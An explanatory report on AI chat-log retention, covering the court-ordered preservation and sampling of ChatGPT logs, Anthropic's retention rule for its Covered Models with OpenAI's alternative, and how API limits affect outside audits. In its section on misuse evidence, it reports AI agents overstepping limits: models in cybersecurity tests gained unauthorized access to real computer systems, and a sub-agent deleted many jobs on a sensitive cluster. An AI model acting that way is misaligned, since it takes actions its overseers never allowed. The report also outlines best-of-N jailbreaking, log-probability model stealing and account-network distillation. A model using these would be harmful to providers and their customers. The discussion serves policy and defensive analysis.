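Wang refused two days later. Wang's second *Order* (2025) repeats a hypothetical from the January hearing, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did that, the remaining chats would understate the copying, and a bigger sample would not correct the error. Suppose users deleted a tenth of all chats, and the deleted chats were five times as likely as the rest to reproduce an article. The rate among the remaining chats would then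 be about 71% of the true rate.

The hypothetical shows that deletion could bias the evidence, but not that it did. People also delete chats because the chats are embarrassing, private or useless. Wang left relevance and proportionality open, and invited the parties to propose a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest. OpenAI later sampled its recent logs, but the results are blacked out in the publishers' public filing.

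### The end of the preservation order

At a May 27 hearing, Wang clarified that the order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), she also tried to reassure users by repeating that nobody would make the data public and that the order was "not forever".

OpenAI then took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, who rejected it on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright. This inference was enough to justify keeping the data.

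Several ChatGPT users filed motions asking Wang to withdraw the order, with little success. She rejected one from Aidan Hunt, as TechRadar's *New judge's ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record of all your ChatGPT* describes. This left OpenAI as the main defender of users' privacy in court. It had an interest in keeping its promises to customers, but it would also benefit if the publishers got less evidence.

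Willison predicted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order might also drive paying API customers to providers whose retention policies a court had not overridden. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with a chatbot like those with a lawyer or doctor, but no such privilege applied in this case.

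Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, explain that Wang approved an agreement negotiated by the two sides on October 9, 2025. The agreement ended OpenAI's duty to keep preserving new chat logs as of September 26, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts listed in an appendix.

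OpenAI returned to its 30-day rule but did not erase everything it had saved under the order. In October 2025, it still held limited user data from April to September. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the month before the order had not yet been erased. Only a small legal and security team could see the data, and OpenAI had not given it to the publishers.

### The 20 million conversations

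The publishers did obtain another set of chats. In May 2025, they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later reduced to 120 million. They then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, which they selected in August from a list of conversation details. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded API customers and all of ChatGPT's business and education products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

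OpenAI de-identified the sample by removing names and other details that could reveal who wrote a chat. It then wanted to search the sample for the publishers' content and hand over only the matches, but the publishers wanted every conversation in it. On November 10, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them all.

OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. The publishers themselves had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. The rest might include love letters, financial plans and questions about immigration. OpenAI cited legal scholarship on the failures of anonymization, and pointed out that the Times had claimed reporters' privilege over logs from a tool called ChatExplorer. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI argued that courts would not let someone suing Google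 read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Wang had compared the case with a copyright suit against Anthropic, in which the company produced five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had produced them voluntarily, so the court there never had to weigh users' privacy.

Wang declined to reconsider, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. He rejected the search proposal and the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but National Law Review (2026) reports that Stein distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose calls the government had recorded, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That is true of nearly every chatbot conversation, so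 the reasoning could apply to other providers' logs.

OpenAI had delivered a first version in December, with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version on January 22. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant.

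### The dispute in late 2026

The publishers kept seeking more logs. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed a decision on penalties for OpenAI's conduct.

In July, the publishers filed a new motion for sanctions. They accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of consumer chats and nearly all its API logs after the lawsuit began, and of compressing tens of billions more. They also allege it kept deleting chats after May 13, including more than a million the publishers had selected for the sample. OpenAI substituted other conversations for these, and for another 731,402 that it lost to a "processing error". The publishers argue that these substitutions left too few chats in which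 ChatGPT had fetched web pages, where they expected to find their articles.

The accusation that OpenAI deleted chats is stronger than the accusation that it compressed them, because deletion is permanent. Compression made the logs harder to search, but OpenAI still recovered the 20 million conversations from compressed storage. If OpenAI deleted chats while the order was in force, it can't defend that by citing its usual policy alone. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about how hard its logs were to search. By their account, an OpenAI witness revealed in April 2026 that the company already had 78 million de-identified conversations. In August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

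The sample now matters to the main case. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes a brief from October 23 in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to instruct the jury that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. The count of 24 could be too low if deletions and substitutions skewed the sample, but nobody can recover the missing chats to check.

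As of November 2, the judge had not decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use, the legal exception that allows some copying without permission, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Whose conversations were protected

Business customers using zero data retention (ZDR) had a technical protection because there was no record for a court to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise did keep records, but the court excluded them, and OpenAI maintained that it did not possess or control those logs. Enterprise customers' protection depended on a contract and on how the judge applied the order.

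Paying for Plus or Pro gave subscribers no more protection from the order than people with free accounts had, and small companies on Team had less protection than large ones on Enterprise. The order also covered API customers without zero data retention (ZDR) and the people using their apps, who might not have known that OpenAI was processing their messages. Europeans gained protection only in October 2025, through the negotiated exclusion.

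OpenAI's older default of keeping chats until users deleted them exposed more conversations to the publishers than the preservation order did, though the order drew most of the public attention. OpenAI could supply the 20 million chats because users had left them undeleted, in some cases for almost three years. Temporary chats from 2024 would have been deleted under the 30-day rule before they could be sampled, which protected those users' privacy but may have deprived the publishers of evidence.

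### Anthropic's change to its consumer terms

Anthropic lengthened its retention period without a court order. On August 28, 2025, it announced that it would train models on conversations from Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. It would keep new and resumed chats from those users for up to five years, while users who declined would stay on the existing 30-day retention period. The change did not apply to business, government or education plans, or to the API.

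Anthropic presented this as a choice, with training already switched on. Existing users saw a pop-up about updated terms with a prominent "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, the training switch. Anyone who clicked the button without changing the switch agreed to both training and the longer retention. Users could postpone the decision until October 8, a deadline Anthropic had moved from September 28. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users chose when they signed up.

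Jachimowicz and colleagues found that preselecting an option usually raises its uptake, so the position of the switch probably mattered. Users could turn it off later, but that would not remove their chats from models Anthropic had already trained. The longer retention period also leaves more for a court to demand, since anyone who sues Anthropic during the five years it keeps a chat can obtain that chat if they persuade a judge it is relevant.

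## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models

The longer retention period that Anthropic introduced for consumers in 2025 did not affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose prompts and outputs the company did not store. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required even these customers to allow 30 days of retention if they used either model. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses objected, and on September 1 Anthropic announced a way for customers to keep the stored data themselves.

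### The rule and its exceptions

The requirement applies to models that Anthropic designates as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as substantially more capable than earlier models and says they would create elevated risk if misused. Two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic later added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each, for a total of six Covered Models by November 2026.

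The rule applies on every platform that offers the models, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Older Claude models kept their existing terms. Anthropic already stored consumers' chats and most business customers' requests, so according to the company, the rule affected only organizations with zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic promised not to train new models on the retained data or use it for anything except safety, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that no employee can read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and each access goes into a log that reviewers cannot alter.

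Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years and has not disclosed its specific criteria for unsafe content. A security company that uses Claude to study malware therefore cannot tell in advance which of its conversations Anthropic might keep longer.

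### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Anthropic's main argument is that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The model refuses most of these requests, and a system that checks each one and immediately discards it can't detect that one account is sending the same question over and over. Keeping the requests makes it possible to detect this pattern.

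This example does not explain why Anthropic needs 30 days, since an attacker's software can send 300 requests in minutes. Slower attacks are a better reason. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive's example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from an employee protecting the company, but together they might suggest an attack.

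Anthropic also wanted to detect stolen accounts. An attacker who steals a company's API key, the code that identifies its software to the provider, can send requests that appear to come from that company. A single request may look normal, but a sudden change in the account's activity could reveal the theft.

### How Amazon enforced the rule in software

Many companies use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several providers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock compares the customer's retention mode with the list of modes the model allows before it accepts a request. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allowed only one mode.

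| Customer's retention mode | What it permits | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nobody stores prompts or outputs | Unavailable |
| `default` | AWS may store data under the model's policy, but does not give it to the provider | Unavailable |
| `provider_data_share` | AWS may store data and share it with the provider if the model requires this | Available |

A company can set a mode for its whole account and override it for a particular project. If an account is set to `none` and one project to `provider_data_share`, only that project can use Fable 5. Its requests to a less restricted model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, still do not go to Anthropic.

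If the customer's mode is not on the model's list, Bedrock marks the model "unavailable" and blocks the request. This affected more customers than Anthropic's description suggests, because those on the ordinary `default` mode also had to change it, even if they had never asked for ZDR. When the models came out, the AWS console had no button for this, so customers had to use a command. Companies could also use AWS's permission rules to restrict employees to the `none` mode, which would block Fable 5 across the organization.

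On Bedrock, customers who did nothing kept their privacy but could not use the model. A company had to choose to share its data, although Anthropic required this for access to its best models. By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 pop-up for consumers had made longer retention the default.

Anthropic's own platform worked similarly. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that an administrator must turn on retention for each workspace (a separate area within a company's account) and accept additional terms. Until then, requests to a Covered Model produce an error. The change applies only to later requests, and other workspaces keep zero data retention.

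AWS and Anthropic describe the storage differently. AWS's documentation states that it shares prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which may keep them for up to 30 days. Anthropic's documentation states that data retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS" and is kept for at least 30 days. Both could be right about the location if Anthropic examines the data on Amazon's servers, but a bank that has to tell its regulator who holds its data would need a clearer answer.

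### What happened to existing agreements

Some customers had negotiated ZDR in their contracts. Forrester told its clients that using one of the new models voided such an agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. The agreements remained valid for older models, so a company could keep its ZDR terms by staying with those. But a company that does so gives up more each time Anthropic designates a new top model as covered.

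The rule could also affect a company that doesn't use Fable 5 itself. Forrester warned that any software supplier could start using the model overnight, before its customers had assessed it. A hospital might keep ZDR for its own requests while a supplier sent the hospital's data to Fable 5 from an account with retention turned on. Forrester advised companies to add explicit terms on data handling and retention to their supplier contracts.

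Microsoft became the best-known objector. Free Press Journal, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while selling it to customers through GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry. The company's legal and compliance teams were reviewing how Anthropic handled data. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, the reported concern was that employees might share confidential information. The two positions are consistent because a cloud company can let its customers accept a risk that it does not want to take with its own data.

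Customers told Anthropic that adding a company that stores their data meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts. Some also had rules limiting who could read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules excluded Anthropic's reviewers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law. That claim is too broad, since European law permits many kinds of storage if a company has a legal basis for them.

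The rule also hindered independent testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the private questions.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI announced on August 19, less than a week after the report came out, that it would keep offering ZDR.

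### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its alternative on September 1, together with Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

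Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer also has to find people to deal with the warnings.

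Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reports that this work had gone on for months. OpenAI's announcement therefore probably did not prompt the design, though it may have influenced the timing.

Anthropic kept the retention requirement, despite Willing's headline. The Stack reported that customers would still have to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor, but that they could do so under their own retention policies. PYMNTS reported that the 30-day period would remain. Anthropic's announcement mentions a rolling window but doesn't give its length.

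Until the new system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention (ZDR). This is hard to reconcile with its earlier argument that retention was "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic had specifically cited the theft of enterprise customers' credentials, yet the exception covered some of those same customers. Its usage policy and automated filters on incoming requests still applied, and it could withdraw the exception. Anthropic may have judged that large, identifiable companies posed little risk, but attackers could still steal those companies' API keys.

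By December 2026, the rollout was still incomplete. The standard rule still applied to all six Covered Models, and customers needed Anthropic's express authorization to use one with ZDR. Anthropic had extended the temporary exception to Fable 5.2, released in November, for eligible customers' internal business applications. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where customers request access, says that the rollout is phased and that submitting the form does not guarantee a place. On Bedrock, AWS coordinates with the provider to grant exceptions for one account and one model at a time, adding `none` to the model's allowed modes for that account.

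### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI accepted the argument that some risks appear only across several interactions. Its existing checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which extends the automated checks to related interactions. The customer controls either the storage where the data stays or, if the data is on OpenAI's servers, the encryption keys.

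When the system finds a possible risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can check its own records and choose whether to share any of them with OpenAI. The main exception is images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI keeps these for manual review even under zero data retention (ZDR) because American law requires it to report such material.

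By November 2026, OpenAI listed several arrangements in its documentation for developers. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Where the data is | Who at the provider can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this | Nobody, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
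| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Nobody; OpenAI receives a category and severity |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires human review |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers |

OpenAI's commitment to ZDR is weaker in this documentation than in the August announcement. Customers still need approval for ZDR, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after notifying them in writing. It can then move those customers to Private Retention, and it can use Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

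Anthropic's June rule was public and applied to every ZDR customer, while OpenAI can impose retention through a letter that only the affected customer sees. OpenAI's approach leaves more customers with ZDR, but outsiders have no obvious way to tell how often OpenAI makes exceptions or whether it treats similar customers alike.

### Whether retention catches misuse

The most direct evidence for keeping logs comes from Anthropic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, says that Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The word "several" doesn't show how many attacks Anthropic missed or could have caught in other ways.

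There is less evidence about the June rule itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage by a suspected Russian state group and large thefts of customer data. Except for one case of illicit distillation, all of the misuse cases involved older or smaller Claude models. Attackers may have avoided the Covered Models, the extra safeguards may have stopped them, or Anthropic may have missed some attacks. The Covered Models had also been available for less than three months. Most customers of the older models already had 30-day retention, so these cases cannot show how much Anthropic gained by extending it to customers with ZDR.

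In one case, criminals stole AI API keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A 30-day log could cover that whole period and help investigators reconstruct what happened, though it would be less help to the organizations attacked in the meantime.

Logs are also of little use if nobody examines them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human-feedback contractors without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with its models during this period. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped warnings from being recorded, so the problem went unnoticed for 11 months. Anthropic later used a newer model to search the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorized tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no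 concerning misuse among them.

That search depended on old transcripts, most of which would have been deleted under a 30-day limit. Similarly, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, and found that models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, in some cases as early as April. Neither example involved customer data, and keeping customers' conversations for a year would create much greater privacy risks. But both suggest that 30 days is enough only if someone suspects a problem within that time.

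If no log was kept, some questions about an incident may never be answered. In another incident from the risk report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent a broad task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm it.

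### What changes when customers hold the logs

Customer-held logs should work best when the customer is the victim. A bank that learns of strange requests from one of its accounts has a strong reason to investigate, and its staff know better than Anthropic's which activity is normal. The logs work less well if the people receiving the warning are responsible for the misuse. OpenAI's design partly addresses this by sending OpenAI a limited signal. Anthropic's announcement describes warnings that go directly to the customer but doesn't explain what Anthropic would learn if the customer ignored one.

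Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts", which is also harder when each company stores its own data. If a criminal used keys stolen from five companies, the monitoring software would have to connect the five sets of requests without exposing one company's conversations to another. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how it would do this.

Keeping the data in the customer's account prevents Anthropic's staff from browsing it and prevents a break-in at Anthropic from exposing the stored copy. But the monitoring software still has to read the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written before OpenAI's technical paper was due, noted that neither company had published an independent audit or explained how its software would read data its employees could not see.

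Customer-held storage also creates records that would not exist under true ZDR, which left nothing for the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI to cover. A company using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would hold recent prompts and outputs, which its opponents in a lawsuit could try to obtain. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed whether someone suing Anthropic could also obtain those logs. Anthropic could argue that the customer controls them, as OpenAI argued about ChatGPT Enterprise.

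If customers held the logs, outside investigators would have to approach each one separately and might not know which to ask. Having a single company hold them does not guarantee access either. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for logs of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. These logs came from tests, not from customers. In a follow-up letter on September 2, he complained that Anthropic had not released them (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

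## API limits and who can test a model

Outsiders who cannot get a provider's logs can still test its models by sending requests through the API. Providers control how many requests an account may send, who may have an account, and what the API returns. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published limits now allow fairly large tests, so identity checks, regional bans and missing features are probably bigger obstacles for researchers than request limits.

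### How request and token limits work

Providers usually limit both the requests an account can send per minute and the tokens (words and word fragments) the model can read and write for it. An account that reaches either limit has to wait. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of an account limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. If it sends 20 requests of 100 tokens each, it must wait even though it has used only 2,000 tokens. Rejected requests also count toward the limit, so software that retries immediately prolongs the wait.

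OpenAI says it limits API use to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. The limits apply to a whole organization, so researchers on the same university account share them. OpenAI has three paid tiers, and an organization moves up automatically as it buys more credit. The table shows the limits for GPT-6 Astra.

| Tier | Total credit purchases required | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly usage limit |
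|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| Launch | $100 | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| Grow | $500 | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

Anthropic also has three standard tiers, Start, Build and Scale, but it assigns them by usage history and account standing. Anthropic's *Rate limits* states that new customers may begin in a lower Evaluation tier, whose limits are unpublished. Anthropic says these low starting limits are meant to prevent fraud and abuse, and it raises them as an organization builds a history.

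### How long a large audit takes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model recommends loans at different rates for two groups of applicants. If the model approves about half of all applications, they need about 19,200 answers per group to measure the difference to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. One comparison therefore takes about 38,400 calls, and six or seven comparisons take about 250,000.

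The next table shows how long 250,000 calls would take with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens each. It uses GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.2 for Anthropic. The audit takes at least the longer of the two times in each row.

| Tier | Time under the request limit | Time under the token limits | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | 50 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes | $500 |
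| OpenAI Launch | 25 minutes | 31 minutes | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | 17 minutes | 3 minutes | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Start | 1 hour 3 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | 25 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | 19 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | $200,000 |

In most tiers, the token limits slow the audit more than the request limit does. Anthropic counts input and output tokens separately, and the output limit slows the audit more. OpenAI counts each call as the larger of its estimated input and the maximum answer length the caller has set. If the researchers allowed answers of up to 4,000 tokens, the audit would take almost 17 hours in the Build tier, even if every answer were short.

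Both companies also restrict sudden increases in traffic. OpenAI advises customers who reach 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Researchers who started at that level and followed the advice would need about an hour in either the Launch or the Grow tier.

None of these times would stop a serious audit, but the cost might. At the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the input would cost $1,250 and the output $2,500, or $3,750 in total. Spending that much would take eight months in the Build tier, but buying $500 of credit moves an organization to the Grow tier. Researchers who can pay for the audit will therefore qualify for the limits they need. They can also halve the price by submitting the calls as a batch, which OpenAI processes when it has capacity. The Launch tier's batch queue is large enough for the whole audit.

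Paying more is less certain to solve the problem at Anthropic, since a new customer may have money but no usage history. If the Evaluation tier allowed 50 requests a minute, for example, the audit would take 83 hours. Customers can ask for higher limits, but the company whose model they want to test decides whether to grant them.

Limits can also change soon after a model comes out. According to *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the company raised GPT-5's limit for the lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. That would cut the loan audit from 69 hours to about four. Researchers who wanted to test GPT-5 soon after its release had to work with the lower limit.

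### Identity checks and regional bans

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that verification required a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI supports its API. Each ID could verify one organization every 90 days.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently allows each person to verify only one account or organization. OpenAI may ask for a selfie to compare with the ID, and it rejects student cards, scans and digital IDs. Some products require business verification in addition to or instead of an ID check, which can involve tax or registration records. If a check fails, OpenAI's staff cannot override the result or give further details, though some applicants may be able to retry or appeal. People who fail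 keep the access they already have.

These rules could hinder legitimate researchers. A professor who has verified a university laboratory could not also verify a separate nonprofit. A small volunteer group may have no business records. The provider also learns through verification who is testing its model, which matters if researchers want to see how the model treats an ordinary customer.

Location can rule people out before they reach an identity check. OpenAI's published list of supported countries and territories does not include China, Russia or Iran. OpenAI may suspend the account of anyone who uses the API from an unlisted country or offers access to it there.

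Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that companies from restricted regions were gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic extended its ban to any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including the company's overseas operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). A Chinese-owned testing firm in Singapore therefore could not buy access to Claude, even if Singapore is a supported location.

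Anthropic has also introduced ID checks for some uses of Claude. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quotes the company saying users may see a verification request when they try to use particular capabilities or during routine checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie, while Anthropic decides how long to keep them.

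### Distillation through 24,000 accounts

AI companies check identities partly to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek made the smaller versions of R1 this way. Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, all three wanted to copy Claude's reasoning or its ability to use tools, and two also targeted its coding. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

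The average was under 700 exchanges per account. An account could send that many requests in about ten seconds at the lowest limit Anthropic now publishes for Fable 5.2. Some accounts sent more. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies at least 3,400 exchanges per account, but even that would take less than a minute. A limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop most ordinary business customers.

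The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The networks also used other companies' cloud platforms, so no single list of accounts covered all the traffic.

Anthropic therefore looked for connections between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also used the content of the requests to identify the campaigns. A request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless by itself, but Anthropic regards tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of coordinated accounts as a sign of distillation.

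Large audits can produce similar traffic, because researchers who test for bias may send the same question thousands of times and change only the group it mentions. The loan audit would need more calls than Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek's entire campaign, so a provider cannot tell the two apart by counting requests. It could look at the number of accounts instead, since researchers have no obvious need to spread an audit across hundreds of false identities.

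The best argument for verification is that it makes opening many accounts harder. If each person can verify only one organization, someone who wants 20,000 accounts needs 20,000 people's documents. Verification could also help researchers by giving the provider a reason not to block their unusual traffic.

Anthropic said in the same announcement that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups. Fraudsters had exploited these routes most often, probably because they offered easier or cheaper access, but independent testers would naturally use them too. Anthropic did not say what the new checks involve or how many legitimate applicants it has turned away.

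Anthropic made the attribution to the three companies itself, and says it has "high confidence" in it based on internet addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it already supported. The account may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the records.

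### What the API leaves out of its answers

Providers also protect their models by limiting what the API returns. Before a model outputs a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An API can return some of these probabilities, usually as logarithms called log-probabilities. A researcher who sees only the word "approve" cannot tell whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

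Log-probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. In *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered part of a commercial model through its API. The attack uses the model's last step, which multiplies an internal list of numbers by a table of weights to get a score for each token. If the internal list has 4,000 numbers, the scores for 100,000 tokens can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list and then reconstruct much of the table.

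Major providers increasingly restrict or disable log-probabilities, according to Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*. That makes it harder to audit what a model saw in training. Such audits can help establish whether a company trained on copyrighted text, or whether a high test score comes from having seen the answers. Most existing methods need log-probabilities, so Lau and colleagues developed one that does not:

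1. Take a document and pick 16 positions in it.
2. At each position, give the model the preceding text and see whether it predicts the next token correctly.
3. Repeat the test with passages from similar documents placed in front.
4. Count how often the added passages correct a wrong prediction and how often they spoil a correct one.

The added passages tend to help with an unfamiliar document but are more likely to interfere with a memorized one. In an example with two patent texts, the passages helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11 for the text the model had trained on, while for the text it had not seen, they helped at 10 and hurt at 1. A test of 100 documents takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 calls, which any of the published tiers would allow in about a minute if it weren't for the token limits.

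On 11 open-weight models with known training data, the method scored 0.952 at separating collections of text the models were trained on from ones they were not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used log-probabilities scored 0.961, so losing log-probabilities seems to matter less than one might expect for this kind of audit.

However, the method also requires prefill, a feature that lets the caller write the beginning of the model's answer for the model to continue. Without it, a chat model may comment on a document instead of continuing it. Lau and colleagues report that some providers have withdrawn prefill for their newer models.

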